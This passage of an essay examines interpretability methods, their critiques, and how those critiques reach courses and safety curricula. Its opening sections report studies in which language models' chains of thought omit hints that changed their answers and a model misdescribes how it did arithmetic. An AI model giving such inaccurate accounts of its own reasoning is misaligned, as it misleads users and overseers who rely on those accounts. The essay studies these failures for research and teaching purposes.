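Turpin's team arranged the solved examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern and justified their answers without mentioning it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues describe that figure as the drop in accuracy in one place and as the share of answers that changed in another, but these are different quantities.

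In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint experiments on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In most cases, a reader of the chain would not have learned what changed the answer.

These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason seems to make it mention hints more often, but R1's score differs by 20 points between the two studies.

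Which text people read also matters. Reasoning models usually write a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. Overall, the acknowledgment appeared in the thinking text in nearly 88% of cases and in the answer in about a third, so a user who sees only the answer gets a worse account. This doesn't prove that chains have become more faithful, because the models differ from Chen's.

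Barez and colleagues also cite work that examined a model's internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined several processes, including something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. This is good evidence that models can misdescribe their arithmetic when asked about it afterward, but weaker evidence about the steps a model writes before answering.

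### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any short text about them has to leave some out. On this view, a missing hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete.

They used three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then gave those chains two other tests:

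| Test | What the researchers do | The chain passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with three dots | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget one step, then ask without a chain | The answer changes for at least one step |

Results varied widely. With the black squares, 58 of 95 chains from a small Llama model passed the filler test on one data set, but with the professor's hint, none of 83 chains from a Gemma model passed either test on another. More than half of the small Llama model's chains passed the unlearning test in every setting, though a chain passes if even one of its steps matters.

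Both tests show whether a chain, or the knowledge in it, affects the answer. They don't show that the chain gives the real reason.

The third piece of evidence is a measure called faithful@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. Out of 128 attempts at a question, let *n* be the number that end in the hinted answer and *c* the number of those that mention the hint:

- faithful@*k* = 1 − (ways to choose *k* from *n* − *c*) / (ways to choose *k* from *n*)

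If 2 of 10 chains mention the hint, the chance that at least one chain in a random draw mentions it is 0.2 for one chain and 0.78 for five. With the professor's hint, Gemma reached almost 0.9 at 16 chains, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, the measure hardly rose in most models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, and argue that luck alone would have produced similar growth for every hint.

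That argument is weak, because luck alone could produce both patterns. In the single-chain experiment on one data set, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of the switched answers and the metadata in 0.4%. If those rates applied to every question, the probability of at least one mention in 16 independent tries would be about 0.95 for the professor and 0.07 for the metadata. The abstract's explanation is "tight token limits", but the experiment collected more chains without making them longer. A user also normally reads only one chain.

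Another reason for doubt is the language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains without any hint words, and the results still held. They don't report a similar check for faithful@*k*, where one false mention among 16 chains counts as a success.

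Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a chain:

- direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original chain) − *p*(original question, original chain)
- indirect effect = *p*(original question, chain written with hint) − *p*(original question, original chain)

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. If adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If keeping the old question but using the chain written under the hint raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three data sets, even though none of these chains mentioned the hint. The chains therefore helped determine the answer. Results for larger models were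 more mixed, and in one the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect.

A chain of thought can mislead the reader even when a hint influences the answer through it. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model reached the hinted answer by treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. That argument may well have led the model toward its answer, but it doesn't show why the model started arguing that way.

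The disagreement is partly about the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to disclose all the relevant causes, while Zaman and Srivastava don't. For a user, what the chain omits may matter more than whether it is called faithful. A doctor who mentions the diagnosis she suspects and then asks for the model's opinion could get a chain that mentions only the symptoms. If her suggestion decided the answer, she will mistake the answer for independent confirmation. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and both teams recommend testing how a chain affects the answer.

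### Compared with other methods

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, thought researchers were holding chain of thought to a standard they didn't apply elsewhere. The post describes a hypothetical tool, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that explains part of a model's computation in plain English and reproduces that computation without error. Researchers would be delighted with it, even if editing the explanation didn't always change the output as expected. They already accept this problem in sparse autoencoders, where later parts of a model can compensate for an earlier change.

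The transformer architecture gives a reason to expect chains to be informative on hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps of calculation it can do before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to pass intermediate results through the text. Models can learn to benefit from meaningless filler instead, but this takes special training and doesn't allow the same long sequences of steps.

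The argument is much weaker for easy questions, which a model can answer without the chain. In July 2023, Lanham and colleagues corrupted chains and found that larger models' answers often depended less on the text. The blog post compares this to making someone say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then letting her finish a sentence about the language of Paris. She would say "French", and the test would count her as unfaithful for not repeating the mistake. The filler test has the same flaw, since a model that can answer without the chain will fail it even if the chain accurately describes its reasoning.

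Sometimes users don't need a faithful chain of thought. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is true however the model found it. A doctor can also check a diagnosis against the textbook reasoning in a chain, even if the model actually matched the patient to similar cases in its training data. But an engineer who wants to know why a self-driving system missed a cyclist can't find out by checking whether the chain is a good argument. If the system detected the cyclist but classified them as a sign, a chain containing "no obstacles ahead" could lead her to look for the wrong fault.

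## How the six methods spread, compared

Two lessons from 2020 help show when teaching caught up with research. In March, Hewitt taught *Analysis and Interpretability of Neural NLP* in CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing. In November, Wallace, Gardner and Singh gave the tutorial *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models* at EMNLP, one of the field's two main conferences along with ACL.

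| Method | Easy to use | Main critique | Critique taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 2014, since the model already computes them | February 2019 | By November 2020 (Wallace and colleagues) |
| Saliency maps | By 2018, as open-source code | 2018 | By November 2020 (Wallace and colleagues) |
| LIME and SHAP | 2016 for LIME, May 2017 for SHAP | April 2019 to February 2020 | By November 2020 for LIME, June 2021 for one limit of SHAP |
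| Probes | March 2018 (SentEval) | September 2019 | By March 2020 (Hewitt) |
| Sparse autoencoders | March 2024 (Neuronpedia) | September 2024 | By January 2025, in a specialist survey |
| Chain of thought | January 2022 | May 2023 | By September 2023, in a survey |

Someone may have taught any of these critiques earlier, so the last column gives only the latest possible date for the first lesson.

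All six methods were easy to use before their main critiques appeared, but the gap between the two shrank from more than four years for attention weights to six months for sparse autoencoders. Later critiques also reached teaching materials faster. The attention critique took up to 21 months to appear in a tutorial, while the chain-of-thought critique took at most four months to appear in a survey. Careless teaching can't explain much of the early spread of the older methods, because for years there was little criticism to teach.

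The order differs for some individual tools. The PyImageSearch tutorial, the Keras example and the Captum tutorial appeared after the 2018 randomization tests, so their writers could have mentioned the tests. The 2017 SHAP paper and the first paper on chain-of-thought prompting each mentioned a limit, so users of those methods didn't have to wait for a critic to point one out.

Faster teaching hasn't obviously changed what people write. Papers describing chain of thought as interpretable still appeared at a fairly steady rate a year or two after the critique.

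### Why people choose a method

The best direct evidence on users' choices is the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked people about a recent project that involved explanations. They received 43 responses and set aside nine from people who had used only models simple enough to read directly. The other 34 could give several reasons for choosing their method:

| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
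| Easy to implement, or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 | 29.4% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 8 | 23.5% |

With so few people, the usual margins of error are wide, from 36% to 70% for ease and from 14% to 45% for rigor. The sample is also mostly academic, with 24 people from universities and six from industry, so it is weak evidence about hospitals or banks. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

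These answers also don't prove that anyone was careless. Choosing the better documented of two equally good methods is sensible, and someone who picks a popular method may assume that other people have tested it. The respondents weren't all following the same trend, since the 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

More worryingly, 15 people said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, while only four complained that they couldn't find an easy off-the-shelf implementation. Five hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct but expected them to be, because the explanations matched what they already believed. Such a match shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. Another three hadn't checked and weren't sure if theirs were correct.

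The survey didn't ask where people had learned their method, so it can't connect any of these choices to a tutorial or a course.

### A tutorial that other lecturers copied

Slides let us trace at least part of that route, because lecturers often credit the people they borrow from. In the EMNLP tutorial, for example, the reading list described LIME and saliency maps as "now standard interpretations". The presenters planned to cover the critiques of attention before explaining why they would concentrate on gradients. One reason they gave was that gradient methods are "(largely) faithful to a model's behavior", a generous description two years after the randomization tests.

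The talk itself was more cautious. According to Wagner's published summary of the recording, the talk described most interpretability methods as not causal, meaning that they don't accurately reflect why the model made a prediction. It warned that some explanations don't depend on the model and only highlight prominent features of the input, such as edges in images, and that a developer can build a model whose gradient maps hide the feature it relies on most. These warnings came at the end, under open problems.

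The tutors knew the limits well. Sameer Singh had helped to invent LIME and had also co-written *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. (Eric Wallace, who led the tutorial, is not the Wallace who criticized attention with Jain.)

UT Austin, the University of Texas at Austin, reused the tutorial in a lecture within about three weeks. The slide that shows LIME's highlights on a text credits the tutorial. The next one, headed "Problems with LIME", has no credit, so the criticism may be the lecturer's own. It lists three problems:

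- The user has to choose how to alter the text and what kind of simple model to fit.
- Running the original model on every altered copy is expensive.
- The assumption that effects add up linearly may be unreliable.

A second slide adds that deleting words leaves text unlike anything the model normally sees.

The same lecture has an unusually clear example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. A toy model scores a review by adding up fixed numbers for its words: −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good" and 0 for "bad". It gives "the movie was good" a score of +1 and "the movie was bad" a score of −2. An explanation that highlights "bad" in the second review looks right but is unfaithful, because the negative score comes entirely from "the" and "movie".

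Greg Durrett, who taught UT Austin's course in 2024, kept the LIME slides, the credit and the toy model. The 2020 slides included the question of whether a model that gives most of its attention to "good" in "the movie was not good" had ignored "not". By 2024, he had added Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights can change while the prediction stays the same, along with a question for students about whether this convinces them. He had also added a citation to a 2022 study in which people misread heatmaps over text.

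The slides' list of LIME's problems, however, is word for word the same in both years. Neither version mentions newer or more serious criticisms, such as the attack that Singh co-wrote or the randomization tests.

Marasović used the tutorial for two parts of *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, a 2022 lecture at the University of Washington, and told students that the slides were "copied & slightly modified". The part on gradients ends with a list of their advantages, including speed and being "visually appealing", and their disadvantages. The disadvantages include that the user needs access to the model's internals, that a tiny change to a word may not mean anything, and that saturation can make gradients misleading.

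Most of this useful advice concerns practical difficulties rather than whether the maps are faithful. The slides also list attention scores as a way to measure a word's importance, without mentioning the dispute at that point. The original tutorial discussed faithfulness in a separate section at the end, so a lecturer who borrows only the section on a method can easily omit the main warning.

Lecturers sometimes reuse slides that were themselves borrowed. Ritter, in *Explanation*, credits many of his slides to Durrett, who had borrowed from the tutorial. A lecture at Bar-Ilan University combines LIME slides by Hung-yi Lee with Hewitt's 2020 Stanford slides. Haw-Shiuan Chang, who taught at the University of Massachusetts, also took the structure of a lecture on interpretability from Lee. Copying saves time and can spread good warnings, but one lecturer's choice of what to put on a slide may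 then affect students at universities where that lecturer never taught.

### One course over several years

Lecturers in Stanford's CS224N revised the material over time. Hewitt, who had co-written the paper on control tasks, taught the topic in 2020, 2021 and 2023. A transcript of the 2021 lecture, *Model Analysis and Explanation*, survives. By 2025 Jing Huang was the lecturer.

Warnings accompanied probing from the start. In 2020 Hewitt spent about fifty slides walking students through one of his own probing papers, then showed one cautionary slide, where he noted that even simple classifiers are powerful and asked, "How do we know what a probing accuracy means?" A year later he told students that probing studies are not causal, citing his own result with random labels and Ravichander's experiments.

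In the 2023 slides for *Model Analysis and Explanation*, Hewitt wrote that probing shows that properties are accessible, "not that they're used by the neural model you're studying".

Huang, in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, went further and taught a test for use. The example is a language model that has to decide whether a price falls within a range:

1. The model reads "between $10.2 and $18.7" and an item that costs $5.87, and answers no.
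2. A linear probe recovers from the model's activations whether the price is above the lower limit, with more than 95% accuracy.
3. Researchers take the corresponding activations from a second prompt, where a $3.50 item is above a lower limit of $1.50, and copy them into the first run.
4. If the model uses this information, it should now treat the first price as above its lower limit. The price is also below the upper limit, so the answer should change to yes.

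Researchers repeat this for many pairs of prompts and count how often the answer changes as predicted. If the model didn't use the comparison, the copying experiment would fail, but a probe could still succeed at step 2.

The warnings about attention took longer to appear. The 2020 slides show what individual attention heads in BERT seem to do but don't mention the dispute, which was by then a year old. In 2021 a student asked whether attention weights are a rigorous measure of a word's importance, since there seemed to be "some back and forth in the literature". Hewitt replied that he would need a second lecture to discuss it properly.

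But later in the same lecture he explained how information from different words mixes in deeper layers, and added that saliency methods measure importance more directly. The 2023 slides cover this only briefly, in a bracketed note on why "interpretable" is in quotation marks and a line that groups attention maps with probes as mere correlations. They therefore understate what students heard in 2021.

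By 2025 the lecture had no section on attention weights. The omission is reasonable if researchers no longer use them to explain predictions, but students will still see attention heatmaps in papers.

Saliency maps got the least critical treatment. The 2020 slides don't cover them. In 2021 and 2023, Hewitt taught the plain gradient and warned that it describes only very small changes. Huang taught integrated gradients. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 slides mention the randomization tests.

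Students may still have heard about the tests from Been Kim, who co-wrote the paper on them and gave the guest lecture that followed Hewitt's in 2023, *Model Interpretability & Editing*. She was due back in February 2026, according to Stanford's schedule, but none of the five suggested readings for that class is a critique of the six methods. The schedule lists the first paper on chain-of-thought prompting under both the prompting class and the reasoning class, but doesn't list Turpin's critique under either. Students therefore learn about chain of thought mainly as a way to get better answers, and have to find out elsewhere why it may be a poor explanation.

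The caveat that appeared most consistently was one Hewitt had discovered himself. Huang also taught a critique from Huang's own research, on the language-model labels that people now use for sparse autoencoder features. The team tested 300 explanations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had written and rated highly. The explanations had a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the words they covered didn't activate the neuron, and a recall of 0.50, so they missed half of the words that did. Intervening on the neurons affected the concept about as much as a random baseline did.

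Researchers who wrote critiques also taught at both 2020 conference tutorials. This suggests that caveats spread partly through the people who found them, and that a course without such a person is more likely to miss them. The inference is only tentative, because these are well-known courses at research universities, where such people are easy to find.

In spring 2026 Stanford offered its first full course on interpretability, with Huang among the instructors, and received more than 200 applications. The course spent one class each on feature attribution and probes before turning to causal methods.

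### A toolkit in the lecture hall

Software and teaching often promote each other. AllenNLP Interpret, a toolkit for explaining the predictions of language models, appeared in September 2019, seven months after *Attention is not Explanation* and about a year after the randomization tests. Its developers could therefore have read both critiques.

All three EMNLP tutors had worked on the toolkit, and Eric Wallace was its lead developer. Their tutorial used it for the coding examples, and the reading list linked to its source code. A few weeks later, UT Austin listed it among recommended packages. It was still listed in 2024, beside Captum and a Google tool, with the comment that the frameworks had "various pros and cons". Hewitt introduced saliency maps in 2021 with a picture from the toolkit's online demo, which he called "a very useful tool", and told students they could try it on any sentence.

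A demo like this helps lecturers because it produces a clear picture in seconds. But it also makes an interpretability method look more settled than it is, because the software always returns a picture and students don't see the cases where experts disagree about what it means. Besides advertising their product, the tutors told viewers that they could easily write the methods themselves and would have more flexibility if they did, and then showed them how, according to Wagner.

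These mentions show that students heard of AllenNLP Interpret in class, but not how many went on to use it or whether they would have found it anyway. Attention weights and chain of thought spread widely with hardly any software, so a good library can help a method spread but isn't necessary.

### What citations can measure

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues measured the influence of interpretability research on the rest of natural language processing. They collected every ACL and EMNLP paper from 2018 to 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384. A classifier sorted the papers by subject. It was only moderately reliable overall, but it distinguished interpretability and analysis papers from others with 78% to 88% accuracy on two test sets.

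Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. In a survey of 138 people, 61% didn't work on interpretability, and 59% of that group said interpretability research helped them ground explanations of their own results.

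That last figure comes closest to measuring standard practice, but the study's category was broad. It included research on robustness and on what happens during training, and a researcher can "ground" a result in earlier findings without drawing a heatmap.

People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, thought it had contributed less to progress than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists may judge the subfield by its average paper, while outsiders see mainly the famous ones. If so, outsiders could easily overrate the methods, though they might also see some of the critiques, since a few of those are famous too. The study can't settle this, because it didn't track whether papers that used a method also cited criticism of it.

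Researchers in other fields have tracked this kind of loss. In a 2009 study in the *BMJ*, Steven Greenberg followed a single claim about a protein and a muscle disease through the papers that cited it. Authors mostly cited work that supported the claim and neglected work that contradicted it, and some repeated hypotheses as established facts. To do the same for attention, someone would have to collect papers that print attention heatmaps and check how many cite the 2019 critiques and whether they describe them correctly, since one attention survey reversed Jain and Wallace's result.

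Cassidy and colleagues examined introductory psychology textbooks in 2019 and found that most of those that explained statistical significance got it wrong. The usual mistake was to say that a significant result is unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation assumes that chance alone is at work, so it can't give the probability that chance is the cause. Statisticians had warned about this mistake for decades, and a textbook has room for a correct definition. Even an old, well-known caveat can fail to reach students, and interpretability's caveats are much newer.

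### Ignorance or incentives

The simplest explanation for careless use is that people don't know the caveats. This fits the library examples without warnings, the slides that leave out the randomization tests, and Kaur's survey, in which few people could say what the plots showed. If this were the whole explanation, better teaching would solve most of the problem.

Moshkovitz and colleagues disagree, arguing that "the core issue is not awareness, but misalignment" between what explanations are for, how researchers test them and how people use them. Orgad and colleagues likewise think the field mainly lacks criteria for judging when interpretability research has succeeded in practice. Several of these researchers had written the best-known caveats. Orgad's co-authors include Byron Wallace and Sarah Wiegreffe, who were on opposite sides of the attention dispute, and Fazl Barez, who led the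 count of chain-of-thought papers. Moshkovitz's co-authors include Himabindu Lakkaraju, who worked on *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. These critics have seen what happens after a critique appears, so their opinion carries some weight, though both groups are also arguing for a research agenda.

Incentives could let an interpretability method spread without evidence that it is useful. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on an agreed benchmark, so one that doesn't work scores badly. Interpretability has no comparable signal. Orgad and colleagues point out that a paper can win acceptance for a new method without demonstrating any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought the work wasn't actionable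 enough.

This argument was meant to explain why interpretability has had little practical effect, but that problem is connected to the spread of disputed methods, because if nobody acts on an explanation, nobody finds out that it was wrong. A medical paper with a misleading heatmap looks as complete as one with an accurate heatmap, and the researchers who wrote it face no consequences for the mistake.

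A lack of alternatives also affects which methods people use. Gradients, probes and sparse autoencoders all require access to a model's internals, which companies often don't give to outsiders. People who use a commercial chatbot can read what it writes about its reasoning but can't train a probe on it, even if they know Turpin's critique. Users of smaller models have more choice. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend using a model simple enough to read directly where feasible, but say that no such design is known for many modern models.

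Ignorance and incentives probably affect different people. Ignorance is unlikely to be the main problem among researchers at leading machine learning conferences, since more than half of their explainability papers claim to test faithfulness. It is a more plausible explanation in medicine or law, where researchers borrow a method to study something else, but nobody has measured it well.

People don't always act on the caveats they know, either. The 2025 paper on predicting which laws apply to a case tested its own explanations, but the paper on classifying cancers mentioned a known limit of Grad-CAM only to explain away a poor result.

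None of these surveys followed anyone over time, so they can't show whether the same people work differently after they learn a caveat. Neither account quite fits the 15 people who told Moshkovitz's team that they couldn't check an explanation, because they knew of a problem but couldn't do anything about it. A warning that their method might be unfaithful would have helped them little without a test they could run.

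## Teaching the methods with their known limits in AI safety

Courses for people entering AI safety research teach some tests students can run, though mainly for probes. Their recent syllabuses concentrate on probes, sparse autoencoders and chain of thought. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP hardly appear, though newcomers will meet them in papers from other fields.

### What safety curricula cover

ARENA is a program of coding exercises for aspiring safety researchers. Callum McDougall, who has written much of it, announced its latest additions in *New ARENA material* (February 2026). BlueDot Impact's *What are probing classifiers* is the first reading in an online course unit on interpretability. The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, introduces interpretability in CeSIA's *What is Interpretability*. At Northeastern University, David Bau's students learn about probes from the Bau Lab tutorial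 *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability*.

| Curriculum | Main caveat | How students meet it in practice | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Steering and similar experiments can fail in ways that are easy to miss | They diagnose a failed steering experiment | February 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | A probe shows what a model encodes, not how the model uses it | No exercise in the explainer | None shown |
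| AI Safety Atlas | Probes and SAEs can't show whether a representation influences behavior | No exercise in the introduction | None shown |
| Bau Lab | A probe can find information that the model doesn't use | They get instructions for checking a probe by intervening on the model | Lecture from February 2026 |

ARENA relies most on practice, and each exercise set takes one or two days. In the probes set, students replicate *The Geometry of Truth*, a 2023 paper by Sam Marks and Max Tegmark on how language models represent true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark call this line of research controversial because other researchers had found that such probes fail to generalize "in basic ways". According to *Linear Probes*, a third-party guide to the exercises, students first check whether the activations separate true statements from false ones. They then shift the activations along the direction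 that separates them to see whether the model's answer changes. This teaches them by experiment the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses.

In the exercises on reasoning models, students also experiment by regenerating parts of a chain of thought and watching how the rest changes, which is a better habit than reading the chain as an explanation. For SAEs, if *SAEs on real models* in the anonymous study guide arena-in-12-weeks describes the course correctly, ARENA uses "feature" for a property of the data, such as mentioning a bridge, and "latent" for a direction that the SAE learned. Students then have to show that a latent matches a feature, which they might otherwise assume.

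McDougall says skepticism is one of the things students get from ARENA that they wouldn't get from a paper and a coding assistant. But he also now recommends that more people use language models to get through the material faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. A student who does this could easily skip an exercise in which the experiment fails.

In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall explains that topics should be active areas of research, which is one reason he wrote no exercises on an older technique, causal tracing. This makes sense for training researchers, but when researchers abandon a method, the syllabus may no longer cover its critiques, even while people in other fields continue to use the method.

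BlueDot's explainer has a good example of the main caveat. A probe might show that a hiring model can identify a candidate's gender, but not that gender affects the model's decision. Yet a few paragraphs earlier, BlueDot makes a similar mistake by suggesting that if a probe on layer 7 of a ten-layer network recognizes cats as well as a probe on layer 10, the last three layers are redundant. A new classifier could work from layer 7, but the network's own output layer was trained on layer 10's activations, so removing the last three layers might break the network.

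The rest of the unit, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Understanding AI*, has five resources, with an hour set aside for them. One is about monitoring chains of thought and another is about probes that detect hallucinations. The optional reading includes Anthropic's report on SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The list doesn't include any of the 2025 comparisons in which SAEs performed worse than simpler methods.

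The Atlas classes both probes and SAEs as observational methods, which is how it deals with the question of whether a model uses the information they find in it. Its separate page of objections, CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, is much less specific, with four short points about the whole field, such as that red-teaming or fine-tuning may work better. A student could finish the page doubting interpretability in general and still trust a wrong label on an SAE feature.

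Bau's tutorial goes furthest in explaining what to do when a probe and an intervention disagree. If the probe succeeds but changing the activations has no effect, the information is probably a by-product. If the probe fails but the intervention works, the model may use the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Bau also taught from his own mistakes, describing a "personal lesson of how to do probing wrong" in his February 19 lecture (Bau Lab, 2026).

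The tutorial's section on control tasks is less reliable. For its "selectivity test", students train a probe on one property, such as tense, and test it on another, such as negation, where it should do no better than chance. This can reveal that the two properties overlap in the data, but Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measures how well the probe can memorize random labels. A probe that had memorized which words are usually past tense would pass the tutorial's test.

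The MIT student group MAIA expects its students to be able to give the strongest cases for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI by the end of week 6, which takes more than remembering a one-line caveat.

### Stress-testing a method while learning it

T. Kirscher wrote the 2026 notebook *When Explanations Lie* for an educational challenge at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. Students train a small network to recognize pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, write five saliency methods from scratch, and then try to make the methods fail.

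In the best part, Kirscher plants a shortcut by adding a bright square to the top left corner of every pneumonia image and the bottom right corner of every normal one. The network trained on these images scores 100% on marked test images and 67.1% on unmarked ones. About 62.5% of the test images show pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would do nearly as well on the unmarked ones.

Students therefore know what the network relies on, which people rarely know about a real model. They pick one marked image and measure how much of each heatmap falls on the square. They also delete pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and average the network's predicted probability of pneumonia across the deletions. A lower average is better because it means the pixels the method ranked highest did support the answer.

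| Method | Share of the heatmap on the square | Average probability during deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 26% | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 27% | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 0.86 |
| Occlusion (hide one patch at a time and record the drop) | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.78 |

Grad-CAM fails to pick out the square. The square covers 1.6% of the image, so a uniform heatmap would have put almost as much weight on it as Grad-CAM did. But Grad-CAM comes second in the deletion test, where lower scores are better. Kirscher's commentary wrongly describes its deletion score as relatively high, when three of the other four are higher. A student who checks the commentary against the table will learn that two reasonable tests can disagree sharply about a method, and that teaching material about misleading explanations can contain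 mistakes.

Occlusion's perfect score somewhat overstates how well it works, because the patch it hides is the same size as the square and can line up with it exactly. Students can test how much the result depends on this match by shrinking the square or replacing it with a stripe, as Kirscher suggests.

The randomization tests are less instructive. Kirscher runs them only on plain gradients, which pass (the trained network's map has a correlation of 0.04 with a random network's map), so students never see a method fail. Guided backpropagation would have been an obvious choice for showing this. In the test with random labels, the network reaches only 53.5% accuracy on its training images, so it hasn't memorized them as the original test requires. Kirscher acknowledges that this version is only a light demonstration.

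MICCAI has published no data on what students learn from the notebook. There is some reason for optimism, because Kirscher's students know where the flaw is and can find out which methods reveal it, whereas Kaur's data scientists had to notice flaws that nobody had mentioned. But knowing where the flaw is also makes the task easier than real work, so success in the notebook may not carry over to it.

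### Presenting the critique papers

In Cambridge's course L193, Explainable Artificial Intelligence, students present research papers to the class, including well-known critiques. They have to explain the experiments and judge them.

The slides on the randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues describe the paper as easy to replicate but too narrow, since it covers only images and a few network designs. They include a proposal for a follow-up in which only some of the training labels are wrong. They omit Yona and Greenfeld's more serious objection that the choice of task may explain why the saliency maps look alike.

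The student who presented Jain and Wallace's attention paper raised more objections. He questioned using other feature attributions as a ground truth, asked whether changing the attention weights was valid, and pointed out that some of the paper's own results favor attention. He also drew a timeline of eleven papers in the dispute, from 2019 to 2024. Many of the surveys that Bibal and colleagues reviewed covered the dispute in much less detail.

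Slides can show what the presenter understood, but not what the rest of the class understood. The format also works better in small seminars than in online courses with hundreds of students, though a large course could assign a one-page review instead.

### Naming the wrong reading

Some guides teach a technique along with the ways people misread it. In 2024 Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda published *How to use and interpret activation patching*, about the kind of copying experiment that Huang taught at Stanford. The researcher compares a run in which the model gives the answer of interest with one in which it doesn't.

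The direction of copying affects the result. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each find the information the model needs:

| How the model uses the heads | Copy A from the working run into the failing run | Copy A from the failing run into the working run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The answer returns | Nothing changes |
| Both heads are needed | Nothing changes | The answer disappears |

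A researcher who copies in only one direction could conclude that head A doesn't matter when it does. Copying from the failing run has no effect in the first row because B still works, and copying from the working run has no effect in the second because B is still missing. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice is practical because they name both the conclusion to avoid and the experiment that would settle the question.

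Education researchers have tested a similar format, the refutation text. The writer states a common misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains the correct idea. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 participants. On average, people who read refutation texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than people who learned without them. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group.

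This is the best evidence for any of the designs here, but it is indirect. The experiments dealt mostly with scientific misconceptions, such as in physics or biology, and measured what people learned from a text. They don't show that a data scientist will read a heatmap correctly at work a month later.

Most caveats in interpretability, such as "Interpret heatmaps with caution", aren't refutation texts because they don't specify which mistake to avoid. For the Keras example with the dog and the cat, a refutation text might read: "You may think that equally bright areas in the two heatmaps had equal influence. They may not have, because the code scales each map to the same maximum. Compare the original values instead." The MICCAI notebook has a warning much like this beside its first heatmaps.

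It would be worth testing whether Kaur's participants would have done better if their printed tutorial had also described the common wrong readings.

### Warnings in the software

A warning in a library's documentation can reach people who never take a course. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) were unusually open about the limits of their library for explaining language models in *Interpreto*. They wrote that scores from different attribution methods can mean different things even when the numbers are similar. They added that a concept nobody can interpret may come from a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad label, and that researchers can't yet tell which.

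They advise users to treat explanations as "diagnostic evidence rather than ground truth" and to confirm them with other tests. In their example, a developer sees plausible highlighted words, but the model still makes mistakes. She tries a second method, which suggests that the model isn't separating "fear" from "sadness", and then traces the mistakes to two data sources that number the emotions differently.

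But this advice comes near the end of the paper. A code example near the beginning uses LIME on the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", and the caption explains that the model predicts joy, "mainly driven by 'thrilled'". That is a causal claim based on a single highlighted picture, which the later advice warns against. Users are more likely to copy the example than to read the ethical statement, so the caveat would be most useful in the example. One extra line of code could delete "thrilled" and print the new prediction.

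Mechanistic Validity's *Linear Probe*, the documentation for a testing tool, explains more systematically what a probe result does and doesn't establish. It describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for a model to use the information. High accuracy is indeed not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is doubtful, because a linear probe can miss information that the model uses.

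### Checklists

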